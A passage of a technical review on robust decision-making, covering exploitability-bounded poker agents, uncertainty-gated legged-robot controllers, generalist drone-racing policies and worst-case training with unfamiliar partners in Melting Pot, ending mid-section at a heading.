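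1. It updates the intervals and the model. If it finds no confirmed weakness, it goes back to the equilibrium strategy.
2. Otherwise it solves for a new strategy at its current p and calculates the exploitability of that strategy in the full game.
3. If the exploitability is over the budget, it moves down the grid until it finds a strategy that passes.
4. If the strategy passes, it tries the next value up, and then one more. It discards any candidate that fails.

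An agent whose candidates all pass can therefore move from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 at the first three checks. Between checks, it plays the accepted strategy unchanged. In Leduc, solving for a candidate takes 6.6 seconds on one processor core, and checking it takes about 3 milliseconds.

### The guarantee

The agent's expected loss per hand, relative to the value of the game, never exceeds the budget ε. This follows from the definition of exploitability alone.

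Let v be the value of the game to the agent. One player's gain is the other's loss, so the value to the opponent is −v and the exploitability of the agent's strategy is

B = (opponent's best possible winnings) + v.

The opponent wins at most B − v on average, whatever it does, so the agent gets at least v − B. The agent only plays strategies for which B ≤ ε, so it gets at least v − ε.

This holds against an opponent that knows the agent's strategy and changes its own play every hand, because B already assumes the most damaging reply. It also holds when the opponent model is wrong, because the calculation of B doesn't use the model. If the agent takes a run of luck for a weakness, it will solve for a strategy that punishes a mistake the opponent doesn't make, and it may win less than the equilibrium strategy would have. But that strategy still had to pass the check, so its average loss can't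 exceed ε.

Li and Huang contrast this with earlier methods, whose guarantees came from how they constructed the response. The contrast is weaker for the 2007 work, because Johanson and colleagues also chose p by measuring the exploitability of their finished responses. CS-RNR differs by doing this during the match, for the game it is playing.

The guarantee covers expected losses, so the agent can still lose more in an unlucky run of cards. The agent also uses a solver's estimate of the value of the game, and any error in that estimate has to be added to the budget.

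The loss limit applies to each hand, so losses can accumulate over a match. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, an opponent that exploited the agent to the limit throughout an 800-hand match would win 120 chips. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) proves a stricter limit for symmetric zero-sum games. Its method risks at most a constant total loss, however many rounds the match lasts, and can still win an amount proportional to the number of rounds if the opponent is exploitable.

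### Results against 24 fixed opponents

Li and Huang designed two groups of 12 opponents for Leduc. The concentrated group plays an equilibrium strategy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The diffuse group deviates slightly at every decision point. Li and Huang ran ten matches of 800 hands against each opponent, using different random seeds and a budget of 0.15.

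CS-RNR was compared with four alternatives. The oracle knows the opponent's strategy and plays the best response to it. The all-or-nothing gate plays the equilibrium strategy, tests a suspected weakness in 10% of hands, and switches to a full best response once its winnings in those hands prove that exploiting the weakness is profitable. The coin-flip agent uses the same model as CS-RNR and picks at random before each hand between the best response to that model and the equilibrium strategy. The constant-p agent solves for a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5.

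| Agent | Gain (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Opponents lost to | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.169 | 24 | 0 | 6.11 |
| All-or-nothing gate | 0.034 | 11 | 3 | not checked |
| Coin flip, half and half | 0.227 | 13 | 0 | 2.04 |
| Constant p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0 | 0.150 |

The gain is the amount above the value of the game, averaged over the last 160 hands. Li and Huang calculated it exactly from the two strategies, so luck with the cards doesn't affect it.

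CS-RNR gained six times as much as the gate but only 18% as much as the oracle. Most of the shortfall came from opponents it never tried to exploit. It departed from equilibrium against only two of the 12 diffuse opponents, because 800 hands were too few to confirm weaknesses in the other ten.

The gate also had too little evidence. Against three opponents, it never got the evidence it required, so the agent kept losing chips on test hands until the end of the match. In the worst of these matchups, it lost 0.068 chips per hand.

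CS-RNR does reasonably well within a tight loss limit because the first steps away from equilibrium add little exploitability. Li and Huang tested this with perfect models of several opponents. Against one that calls far too often, a response at p = 0.5 won 46% as much as the best response, with only 6% of the best response's exploitability. Up to p = 0.3, no response to any of these opponents had an exploitability above 0.06.

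### Why flipping a coin is a poor hedge

The coin-flip agent gained more than every other agent except the oracle, and it didn't lose to any of the 24 opponents. But its exploitability reached 2.04, nearly 14 times the budget, compared with 0.15 for a strategy solved at the same p with the same model.

This is because the agent plays an unmodified specialist in half of its hands. If it plays the specialist a fraction p of the time, a perfect opponent can win up to p times the specialist's exploitability. The equilibrium hands don't offset this loss, because equilibrium play wins nothing extra from an opponent that makes no mistakes. If a blend's exploitability is 2.04 at p = 0.5, the specialist's must therefore be at least 4.08.

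Specialists this exploitable can arise even when the opponent model is close to equilibrium. Against an equilibrium opponent, many actions earn the same amount. A best-response calculation does not need to balance them, so the resulting strategy may always bluff with a certain card, or never do so. In Li and Huang's tests with perfect models, the most exploitable best response, at 3.01, was the one designed for the mildest opponent.

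A restricted solve avoids this problem because the opponent in the modified game is partly free to choose its own strategy. If the agent always bluffed with the same card, the opponent would use that freedom to exploit it, so the solution balances its bluffs wherever there is little to exploit in the model.

Making the coin less likely to land on the specialist limits the loss but also removes most of the gain. To be sure of staying within a budget of 0.15, the agent could play this specialist in only about 4% of hands. By proportion, its average gain would fall from 0.227 to about 0.02.

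The coin flip also exceeded the budget in the two other games that Li and Huang tried. Its exploitability was 4.4 times the budget in a small version of Liar's Dice and ten times in a five-rank version of Leduc.

### Opponents that set a trap

The 24 opponents never changed their play. To test the loss limit, Li and Huang added three opponents that adapt and compared CS-RNR with a version that had no budget.

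One opponent calculated the best response to the agent's current strategy before every hand. CS-RNR's largest expected loss on any hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly the exploitability it had calculated for the strategy it played on that hand. The version without a budget lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand.

Another opponent played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the best response. CS-RNR responded to the bad play by raising p, but it lost only 0.009 chips per hand on average. The version without a budget lost 1.25 on average, and more than 3 on some hands.

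The last opponent played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands and then began to make large mistakes. CS-RNR neither lost nor gained from this change, and it was still playing the equilibrium strategy at the end. Its counts cover the whole match, so the 400 normal hands diluted the evidence of the mistakes. The statistical guarantee for the confidence sequences assumes that the opponent's strategy is fixed, but the loss limit doesn't need that assumption.

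Li and Huang ran the same three tests in all three games, 36,000 hands in total, and found no hand on which the expected loss exceeded the calculated exploitability by more than a tolerance of 0.005 chips. The proof already rules out larger violations if the program is correct, so this mainly tests the code. The losses of the version without a budget are more informative, because they show how much an agent that trusts its model can lose to a simple trap.

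### How much the schedule adds

The constant-p agent is much simpler than CS-RNR and gained almost as much, 0.193 chips per hand compared with 0.209. Its exploitability never went above 0.143. Li and Huang argue that it stayed under the limit only because p = 0.5 happened to add little exploitability against these models. In a smaller test with six opponents, a constant p of 0.7 reached an exploitability of 0.248, 65% over the limit.

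In the same test, adjusting p during the match seemed to add little gain. With a budget of 0.15, CS-RNR gained 0.160 and a constant p of 0.5 gained 0.155. With a budget of 0.30, CS-RNR gained 0.234 and a constant p of 0.7 gained 0.235, both within the limit. Li and Huang also chose the best constant p on one group of opponents and tried it on the other. Both times the best p was 0.5, and it stayed within the budget. So most of the benefit seems to come from solving for a restricted response at a reasonable p. The exact check adds assurance that a new opponent won't make the chosen p too risky.

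Li and Huang designed the 24 opponents themselves, which is another reason for caution. In Liar's Dice, they also tested 12 opponents they hadn't designed, taken from partly finished runs of a program that searches for an equilibrium. CS-RNR gained something from 11 of the 12, but its average gain was only 0.0065 chips per hand, compared with 0.0055 for the constant p. These opponents played close to equilibrium, so there was less to win.

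### When the evidence never arrives

CS-RNR exploited more opponents in longer matches. With a different formula for the intervals and a margin of 5 points, it exploited one of the 12 diffuse Leduc opponents in 800 hands, five in 2,400 and seven in 5,000. At 5,000 hands, however, it lost about 0.002 chips per hand to each of two opponents, so a poor model can cause a small loss as well as a missed gain.

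The five-rank version of Leduc has 780 decision points, so the same number of hands provides fewer observations of each. Li and Huang designed 12 opponents for it with isolated blunders, and three met the admission rules set before the experiment was run. All three blundered when they held a pair and faced a bet. An oracle would have won between 1.30 and 1.39 chips per hand from them. CS-RNR gained nothing in 800 hands because this situation was too rare for it to confirm the weakness. The coin-flip and constant-p agents also gained nothing.

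The test shows that an agent can miss a great deal of value while its safety check works perfectly. It can't show how common this failure is, because it selected for it by requiring, as one of the admission rules, that the weakness lie in a situation that small samples mostly missed.

The check itself is harder to extend to large games because Li and Huang's calculation goes through every possible line of play. The day-long calculation that Johanson and others used for limit Texas hold'em would be far too slow for an agent that must check several candidates during a match. An approximate search for the most damaging opponent would be faster, but it might miss a strategy's worst weakness, and an unsafe strategy could then pass the check. To preserve the guarantee, an approximation would have to overestimate the possible loss, and Li and Huang leave developing one to future work.

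### A learned switch between greedy and conservative play

Other researchers train a neural network in advance to recognise opponents, which avoids solving the game repeatedly during a match. *Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, GSCU. Before a match, GSCU learns to summarise an opponent's policy as a list of numbers, and it trains a single network to respond to any opponent described this way. During play, it keeps a probability distribution over possible descriptions of its current opponent, which it updates as evidence comes in.

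GSCU uses an adversarial bandit algorithm to switch between a greedy policy, which responds to the system's current estimate of the opponent, and a fixed conservative policy. Such algorithms give each option a weight, pick at random according to the weights, and increase the weight of an option that has been producing good results. They don't assume that the opponent stays the same. Despite the paper's title, the switch therefore depends on how well each policy has been performing, and the system's certainty about its opponent affects it only indirectly.

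Fu and colleagues show that switching this way gives a better theoretical bound on regret than always using either policy. *Exp3.P-Based Autonomous Decision Algorithm Against Nonstationary Opponents With Partially Known Policies* describes a later algorithm with much the same design and also proves a regret bound for it. These bounds apply to total regret over many rounds and don't limit the loss in any one hand. Whenever both policies have some weight, the agent in effect flips a weighted coin between a specialist and a safe strategy, so it has the same problem as Li and Huang's coin-flip agent.

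Fu and colleagues tested GSCU in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, and in a predator-prey game. They tested it against opponents from training, unseen opponents, a mixture of the two, and opponents that adapted during play. They report that GSCU did better than the leading methods of the time.

A later test by another team was less favourable to GSCU. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration*, trained several systems on 40 Kuhn poker opponents and tested them on ten others, with 100 hands against each. GSCU averaged −0.041 chips per hand. An ordinary network with a memory of earlier hands, which the team called a generalist, averaged 0.012. The team's own system, PACE, averaged 0.047, and the best response to each opponent averaged 0.077.

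GSCU's score was negative but still slightly better than the result an equilibrium strategy guarantees, because the systems always played first, and the first player in Kuhn poker loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand (about 0.056) when both sides play perfectly. GSCU captured only about 11% of the extra winnings available, compared with 77% for PACE. Even GSCU's small improvement over equilibrium is uncertain, since its score had a standard deviation of 0.021 across three training runs.

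Ma and colleagues attribute the result to a low starting point and a short match. GSCU's results improved during the match, but its conservative policy was the equilibrium strategy, which doesn't try to exploit opponents. The developers of a competing system ran the comparison, although they kept GSCU's original settings for this game. The test opponents came from the same two-parameter family as the training opponents, so the test gives little information about other kinds of opponent.

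Unlike CS-RNR, PACE looks for evidence. During training it earns a bonus for behaviour that makes its opponent easier to identify. In the first ten hands of a match it plays more aggressively, so about 64% of hands end with both players showing their cards. This loses it some chips early on but wins it more later. PACE has no loss limit, but CS-RNR's check would work just as well on a strategy designed to gather information. An agent could therefore use part of its allowed loss to reach the rare situations that CS-RNR didn't observe often enough.

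## A walking robot that shifts to a robust gait when conditions look unfamiliar

A robot that steps onto slippery ground may have less than a second before it falls, whereas CS-RNR can wait hundreds of hands before it acts on a suspected weakness. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes a controller for a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The controller updates its estimate of the conditions 50 times a second and adapts the robot's gait to them while they resemble those in training. As they become less familiar, it shifts towards a robust gait that it learned while the robot was being pushed. The first version of the paper reported only simulations, and the 2026 journal version added trials on a real robot.

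### Estimating the conditions from the last 16 steps

In a simulator, researchers know everything about the robot and the ground. In the first version of GRAM, they varied the friction from a quarter to twice its normal value, took up to 1 kg off the robot's weight or added up to 3 kg, made each motor up to 20% weaker or stronger, and added errors to the joint angles. In a second, wider training set, they also froze one of the robot's 12 joints in some runs.

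Teacher-student training uses this knowledge in two stages:

1. The teacher policy receives the true conditions. A network called an encoder compresses them into a short list of numbers, z, and the policy uses z and the robot's sensor readings to choose a target angle for each joint. The encoder and the policy learn together by trial and error, so z comes to contain whatever helps the robot walk.
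2. Nobody can supply the true conditions outside the simulator. The researchers therefore train another network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from the last 16 steps of sensor readings and joint commands. They penalise the squared difference between its estimate and the teacher's z. The student is the same policy running on the estimate.

Sixteen time steps last about a third of a second. That can be long enough to infer the conditions, because they affect how the body responds to a command. For example, a heavily loaded robot sinks further with the same leg movement.

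The approach was already well established in legged robots. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a policy and an adaptation module entirely in simulation, and a real robot then walked over sand, rocks and long vegetation without further training. A more recent paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, merges the two training stages into one.

The adaptation module's weakness is that it always produces an estimate. If a joint freezes and no training run included a frozen joint, the module still outputs some z. That z may describe a robot very different from the real one, in which case the policy adapts to the wrong conditions.

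### How disagreement becomes a variance

One way to detect an unreliable estimate is to train many networks and check whether they agree. They all learn to give the right answer on the training data, but nothing forces them to agree elsewhere. Training and running many networks takes a lot of compute. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) proposed a substitute that needs less compute, called an epinet, a small add-on that gives one network a range of possible answers.

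In GRAM, the epinet receives features of the recent history h and a list of random numbers ξ. The estimate of z is

estimate(h, ξ) = base(h) + epinet(h, ξ).

During training, the correct z doesn't depend on the random numbers ξ, so the epinet learns to give nearly the same estimate for every ξ on histories like those in the training data. On an unfamiliar history, different values of ξ can produce quite different estimates.

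*Deep Exploration for Recommendation Systems* (2021) describes the usual construction, which combines a main network with a prior network. The prior network keeps its random initial weights, so its output varies with ξ everywhere. The main network learns to cancel this variation on the training data, but the variation can remain where there was no data.

At each step, GRAM draws several values of ξ and calculates the mean and variance of the resulting estimates of z. If z were a single number, estimates of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 would have a variance of 0.01, while estimates of 1, 2 and 3 would have the same mean but a variance of 1. Since z is a list, GRAM adds the variances of its components to get a total, v.

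### The blending formula

GRAM reserves one value of z, called z_rob, for the robust gait. This is a list of zeros. The policy receives

z = α × (mean estimate) + (1 − α) × z_rob,

where

α = exp(−β × max(v − δ, 0)).

When v is at or below δ, α is 1 and the robot adapts fully to the estimated conditions. As v rises above δ, α falls towards 0 at a rate set by β.

Queeney and colleagues set both constants from values of v recorded in familiar conditions. They set δ at the 90% quantile, the value that 90% of the recordings fall below, and choose β so that α drops to 0.01 at the 99% quantile. This gives

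β = ln(100) / (99% quantile − 90% quantile).

Suppose the two quantiles are 0.2 and 0.5 (these numbers are invented). Then β = 4.605/0.3, or about 15.4, and α depends on the variance as follows:

| Variance v | α | Gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | Fully adaptive |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | Slightly more robust than adaptive |
| 0.35 | 0.10 | Mostly robust |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | Almost entirely robust |

With the constants set this way, about one familiar step in ten has a variance above δ, and about one in a hundred gets an α of 0.01 or less. The robot therefore sometimes shifts towards the robust gait even when conditions are familiar.

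The weight α is also not a probability, and unlike a break-even confidence, it does not account for how much harm a wrong guess would do. GRAM's constants depend only on how unusual the variance is, so they would be the same for a robot walking on a gym mat and one walking beside a cliff.

Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, warn that for modern general-purpose robot policies, unfamiliar observations alone are not a reliable sign that the robot is about to fail, since a new floor pattern, for example, may be harmless. They measure how much the actions generated by a small ensemble of policies differ, and detected failures with accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. GRAM's variance lies somewhere between a measure of unfamiliar observations and a measure of disagreement about actions. It concerns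 the estimate of z, which matters for walking, but a large disagreement about z need not change what the legs should do.

### What the robust gait learns

The value z_rob gets its meaning only from training. In each round, Queeney and colleagues assign some simulated robots to adaptive training and others to robust training. The adaptive group receives the teacher's z and walks normally. The robust group receives z_rob in place of any information about the conditions, and an adversary pushes the robots' bodies part of the time.

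The adversary is a second policy that learns which push direction most reduces the robot's reward. The walking policy learns to withstand these pushes, so z_rob becomes associated with movements that work when something is going wrong for an unknown reason.

Assignments alternate between rounds, so a single run can include both kinds of training. A robot may have to switch to its robust gait halfway through a stride it started in the adaptive gait. After this stage, the researchers train the adaptation module and epinet without the adversary to keep the variance low in familiar conditions.

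The adversary only pushes the robot, so the method relies on resistance to pushes carrying over to frozen joints and uneven ground. Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that performance in unfamiliar conditions depends on how well the adversary represents the worst cases.

### Results in simulation

Queeney and colleagues compared GRAM with two simpler policies. The adaptive policy used teacher-student training alone. The robust policy trained against the same adversary but didn't estimate the conditions it was in. The scores are normalised rewards, which rise when the robot keeps to its commanded speed and moves smoothly.

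| Policy | Familiar | Mildly unfamiliar | Very unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Robust | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the gate | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

GRAM scores within 0.02 of the better of the two simpler policies at both extremes, and beats both in the middle. But if every run were either familiar or very unfamiliar, the adaptive policy would have a higher average than GRAM when more than eight in nine runs were familiar, and the robust policy would when fewer than one in six were. These proportions are rough because the scores are rounded, and an average reward doesn't show how often the robot fell.

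The first version included a test on rough ground, although all training was on flat ground. The adaptive policy failed as the ground got rougher. The other two declined only modestly, and GRAM did best. In the same experiments, the average α was high in familiar conditions and fell as conditions moved further from the training set. After training on the wider set with frozen joints, α was higher on average, as it should be if it measures distance from what the robot has practised.

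### How much the gate contributes

The last row of the table shows GRAM with the same training but without the uncertainty gate, the formula that moves z towards z_rob. This version scored 0.55 in very unfamiliar conditions, compared with 0.42 for the adaptive policy and 0.58 for the full system. GRAM therefore kept about 0.13 of its 0.16 advantage over the adaptive policy without the gate, so most of the gain appears to come from joint training.

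This is possible because one network produces both gaits. Practice against the adversary changes weights that the adaptive gait also uses, so the adaptive gait becomes sturdier too. The gate adds 0.03 in very unfamiliar conditions and subtracts 0.01 in each of the others. With differences this small, luck in training could account for part of the effect.

Queeney and colleagues also trained the adaptive and robust policies separately and switched between them when the variance crossed a threshold. This approach scored 0.41 in very unfamiliar conditions, slightly below the adaptive policy alone, even though the robust policy scored 0.59 when it ran from the start.

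One plausible explanation is that the switch comes too late. The variance rises only after the new conditions have affected the robot's movements, and by then the robot may be off balance in a way that the robust policy wasn't trained to handle. GRAM's alternating assignments include such transitions in training. In poker, too, a single strategy computed for both aims was safer than a coin flip between two strategies.

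### Trials on a real robot, and a gait that was too cautious

In the hard trials on the real robot, GRAM succeeded 15 times out of 15, the robust policy 12 times and the adaptive policy twice. Even with so few trials, the adaptive policy's failure is clear, but the evidence that GRAM is more reliable than the robust policy is weaker. If those two were equally reliable, all three failures in their 30 combined trials would still come from the robust policy about one time in nine. GRAM's 15 successes are also consistent with a failure rate as high as 18%.

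The robust policy's caution itself caused failures. The policy walked with its legs wide apart, and this gait got the robot stuck. A wide stance makes the robot harder to tip over, so it is a sensible response to an adversary that can only push. But it also needs more room, and being pushed would not teach the robot to keep its feet clear of obstacles.

Engineers more often complain that conservative control is slow or inefficient. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) criticises both worst-case control and training across a wide range of simulated conditions on these grounds. In Queeney and colleagues' first simulations, the robust policy became more conservative when the training set included frozen joints, and it scored lower in familiar conditions. The stuck robot's problem is more serious, because it shows that a policy that limits the worst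 loss from one kind of danger can increase the risk from another. A designer therefore can't assume that moving towards the robust gait always makes a robot safer.

### Other robots with a fallback

GRAM responds to conditions only once they affect the robot's body. *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (Singh, Aluckal and colleagues, 2026), which names GRAM as the closest earlier work, instead uses uncertainty to choose a route. Its network uses the shape of the ground ahead and the commanded speed to predict where the robot's feet will land. It needs both because ground that is safe at a slow walk may not be safe at a faster one. The network was trained on flat ground at a constant speed, and its predictions disagree more when either the ground or the speed is unfamiliar. A planner then steers the robot around places where the disagreement is high.

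In ten simulated planning runs, this reduced the mean feasibility error by 37%. That error is the difference between the stability calculated from the predicted footholds and from the actual ones, so it doesn't directly measure falls. The idea of giving uncertain things more room is older. In *Learning Resilient Behaviors for Navigation Under Uncertainty*, Fan, Long and colleagues (2019) trained a mobile robot to keep further away from obstacles whose movements it could not predict well.

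Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PROOF*, built a fallback for a robot that sees the ground through a depth camera. Bright light, reflections or a blocked lens can corrupt the image, and the robot may then step in the wrong place. A teacher policy receives a map of the ground, but on ordinary terrain the researchers sometimes remove the map so that the teacher also learns to walk by feel. A student policy estimates the map's features from the camera, and a gate removes those features when the image looks unreliable.

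The team tested the robot in simulation on rough ground, slopes and stairs, with heavy disturbances to its camera. A version whose teacher had never practised without the map completed none of its runs. A version with that practice but no gate completed between 73% and 96%, depending on the terrain, and the full system completed between 95% and 100%. As in GRAM, practising the fallback accounted for most of the improvement. The gate helped most when going up stairs, raising the success rate from 73% to 95%.

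Wang and colleagues chose a gate that is either open or closed because their teacher had only received the map's features in full or as zeros. A partial blend would give the policy inputs it had never trained on. GRAM's formula could have the same problem, but its encoder's outputs start near z_rob and move away during training, so the policy gets at least some early training in the region between. To keep the hard gate from flickering, Wang and colleagues use two thresholds on a reliability score that runs from 0 to 1. The gate closes when the score falls below 0.5 and reopens only when it reaches 0.8.

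The gate missed 3% of images with the kinds of corruption used in training and 24% of images with two held-out kinds, stripes and oval reflections. The underlying score still ranked images with the held-out corruptions below clean ones almost perfectly. Much of the problem therefore lay in the cut-off of 0.5, which suited the training corruptions better than the new ones. A designer can't correct the cut-off in advance without examples of the new corruptions.

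On the real robot, 173 of 180 trials with a disturbed camera succeeded. All seven failures occurred on stairs, and five involved motion blur, which was not one of the three severe disturbances used to train the gate. The team did not test disturbances on gaps and high platforms, because a robot can't prepare to jump a gap it can't see. The fallback therefore protects the robot only on terrain it can walk by feel.

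Another option is to adapt the policy to the new conditions. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*, collected about 30 minutes of data from a two-legged robot in its new conditions, used it to correct a learned model of how the robot moves, and trained the policy further in that model. The original policy failed every trial. The adapted policy succeeded in four of five trials with a 15 kg load and all five on oiled ground. This approach recovers the benefits of specialisation without making the gait permanently cautious, but someone has to keep the robot safe while it gathers the data.

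### Drone racing with no uncertainty gate

If joint training accounts for most of GRAM's benefit, a sufficiently varied training set might make the gate unnecessary. Drone racing is a demanding test of this, because a drone can fly at more than 80 km/h and a single crash often destroys it. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (Green, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares specialists, each trained on one track, with a generalist trained on a changing collection of tracks. None of these policies measures its own uncertainty.

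The generalist trained on 96 simulated tracks at a time. A generator drew a smooth closed curve and placed gates along it, so a drone could always fly through them. When the policy's reward on a track stopped changing, the program was likely to replace that track with a new one. Placing gates at random instead cut the final score by half.

On 40 tracks that the policies had never flown, the generalist completed 69.8% of its runs. An earlier generalist completed 2.4%, even though Green and colleagues limited its thrust to help it, and the single-track specialists completed none. On four standard tracks, where each specialist flew the track it had trained on, the specialists' lap times were on average 14.5% shorter than the generalist's. The generalist took 9% longer than the specialist on one track and 37% longer on another.

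The specialists failed because they had effectively memorised one flight path. Green and colleagues added a gate to a track at a point the drone already flew through, so it didn't need to change course. The drone cleared the new gate, then lost control and crashed. Another specialist, tested on a new track, turned the wrong way at the first gate, apparently because its training track had required that turn.

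The break-even calculation from the two-scenario example applies to these results. Green and colleagues score a successful run as one divided by the lap time in seconds, and a crash as zero. On the Figure8 track, the specialist scores 0.393 and the generalist 0.340. On unseen tracks, the specialist scores almost nothing and the generalist averages 0.165. A pilot who wanted the highest average score should therefore use the specialist only when at least 76% sure that the track is Figure8. But a crash is worse than an unfinished lap. If each crash subtracted a full point, about the score of three successful laps, the break-even confidence would rise to about 94%.

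A generalist can also be the starting point for training a specialist. When Green and colleagues trained the generalist further on a single track, it lapped faster than a specialist trained from scratch, using about 23% as many training iterations on average. A racing team could keep the generalist for unfamiliar tracks and train a specialist from it for each known one.

The 69.8% success rate may overstate how well the generalist copes with new conditions, because 31 of the 40 test tracks came from the same generator as the training tracks. People designed the other nine. The test therefore mostly measures performance on new tracks of a familiar kind. Green and colleagues have not yet established how the policy handles different families of tracks, moving gates or new obstacles. They recommend a provably safe fallback controller wherever a crash would endanger people.

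## Cooperating with unfamiliar partners in a cooking game

The racing drones couldn't measure their own uncertainty, so their performance on a new track depended on the tracks they had practised on. In team games, the partner is often unfamiliar. An agent that has learned to cook with one partner may be useless with another who has different habits, even in the same kitchen. Villin and colleagues prepare for this by letting an adversary decide how often the agent practises with each partner. One of their two test problems is a cooking game from Melting Pot, a suite that DeepMind researchers built to measure how agents cope with unfamiliar agents.

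### How Melting Pot tests agents

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, build each test from two parts. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents that the testers trained in advance to fill some of the player slots. Researchers can train their own agents on the substrate in any way and for as long as they like, but never with the background agents. Their agents cannot keep learning during the test.

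The agents under test outnumber the strangers in resident mode and are outnumbered by them in visitor mode. A universalisation test uses copies of one policy for every player. Leibo and colleagues use self-driving cars to explain why these tests are needed. A manufacturer doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic, so they have to drive well in both cases.

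The score is the average reward per tested agent. Rewards to the background agents don't count, so an agent that exploits its partners can score well. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring the partners' rewards separately to check for harm to others.

The 2021 version of Melting Pot had just over 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 250, on more than 50 substrates, and adds games in which players have different roles.

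The tester draws each agent independently from the trained population, so a team can't rely on a fixed division of labour. Suppose a population consists of one cook who only fills pots and one who only serves. Two independent draws pick the same cook twice half the time, and then the team serves no soup. Leibo and colleagues penalise such populations on purpose. They advise training generalist agents, and add that where specialisation matters most, a population needs a lot of redundancy to do well.

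*PopGen* (2026) describes an agent in the cooking game Overcooked that had settled on plating soup after self-play, or training only with copies of itself. With a partner who also plated and served, it put no onions in the pot and fetched a dish about once in 20 episodes. An agent trained with a more varied population put in about five onions per episode with the same partner. When the partner filled the pot but never started it, the self-play agent fetched 22 dishes per episode and served nothing.

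### A game between the learner and nature

Training with many partners is the obvious remedy, but it requires deciding how often each one appears. Usually, they all appear equally often. Villin and colleagues treat the choice as a game in which the learner picks a policy π and an imaginary opponent, called nature, picks a mixture β that gives each scenario a weight. In a two-player task, there is one scenario for each partner and one for playing with a copy of oneself. The learner tries to maximise the policy's average score on the mixture, U(π, β), and nature tries to minimise it. The worst mixture for a fixed policy is a single scenario, so a policy that solves the game is a maximin policy for the training scenarios.

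The game has a value, which means that the learner's best guaranteed score is the same whether it commits to a policy before nature chooses the mixture or after:

max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β).

The proof treats a policy that acts partly at random as a random choice, made before the game starts, among deterministic policies. The score is then linear in both the probabilities of that choice and nature's weights. With finitely many partners, actions and steps, the classical minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

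The solution guarantees a higher average score than a best response to the worst mixture might. In the two-scenario example with only the two specialists available, the worst mixture is an even split. Always running the A-specialist is a best response to that mixture and averages −45 on it, but scores −100 if every run is B. Tossing a coin between the specialists averages −45 on every mixture, including the even split.

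The proof holds when the learner controls only one player. If two copies of a policy play together and each randomises separately, their joint score contains products of the lottery's probabilities, so it is no longer linear in them. The proof therefore doesn't cover a policy playing with its own copy, a scenario that Villin and colleagues include in both of their problems.

### Training against a moving mixture

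To find a solution, Villin and colleagues use gradient descent-ascent, in which the learner and nature take small steps in opposite directions:

1. The policy starts with random settings, and every scenario starts with the same weight.
2. The program calculates the policy's average score in each scenario, or estimates it from sample games.
3. Nature lowers each weight in proportion to the score in that scenario. The program then adjusts the weights so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
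4. The policy takes a small step that raises its average score under the weights from before this change.
5. After many rounds of steps 2 to 4, the program returns the policy from a randomly chosen round.

Suppose a policy scores 10 with Ann and 4 with Bob, and each partner has a weight of 0.5 (these numbers are invented). With a step size of 0.05, nature subtracts 0.5 from Ann's weight and 0.2 from Bob's, leaving 0 and 0.3. Adding 0.35 to each brings the total back to 1, so the policy now practises with Ann 35% of the time and with Bob 65%.

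That is sensible if the policy could do better with Bob. But if Bob is so unhelpful that nobody could score more than 4 with him, he is a hopeless scenario, like D in the earlier example. Nature will then keep choosing him instead of Ann, with whom the policy could improve.

The regret version changes only step 3, where nature now raises each partner's weight in proportion to the policy's regret with that partner. If the best possible score is 16 with Ann and 4 with Bob, the regrets are 6 and 0. The same step size then gives Ann a weight of 0.65 and Bob 0.35, the reverse of the maximin update.

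To keep using scores, Villin and colleagues assume that in every scenario at least two policies score differently. This excludes partners who completely cancel out the learner's actions, but nature can still waste most of the training on a partner with whom the best policy scores only slightly more than the worst.

In the cooking game, Villin and colleagues trained a separate policy for 10 million steps to estimate the best possible score with each partner. For ten partners that comes to 100 million steps, two and a half times the budget for training the main policy.

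Researchers who build prediction models call the same objective group distributionally robust optimisation. Groups in a dataset take the place of partners, and training minimises the average loss under the worst mixture of groups. Konti, Tschand and colleagues apply it to patients who have had different medical tests in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026). A group whose tests reveal little is much like Bob, because its loss is high whatever the model does. They therefore subtract an estimate of each group's lowest achievable loss, which turns the objective into minimax regret.

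On breast-imaging records, Konti and colleagues' full method had a worst-group loss of 1.05, compared with between 2.44 and 3.69 for three rival methods. It did less well when they gave four small cardiology hospitals entirely separate sets of tests, with a worst regret of 0.219 compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for the alternatives. The researchers attribute this partly to unreliable estimates of the achievable loss. For one hospital with 123 patients, a margin for statistical error cut the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so the method was trained as if that hospital's loss could fall much further than it probably could.

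### Three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

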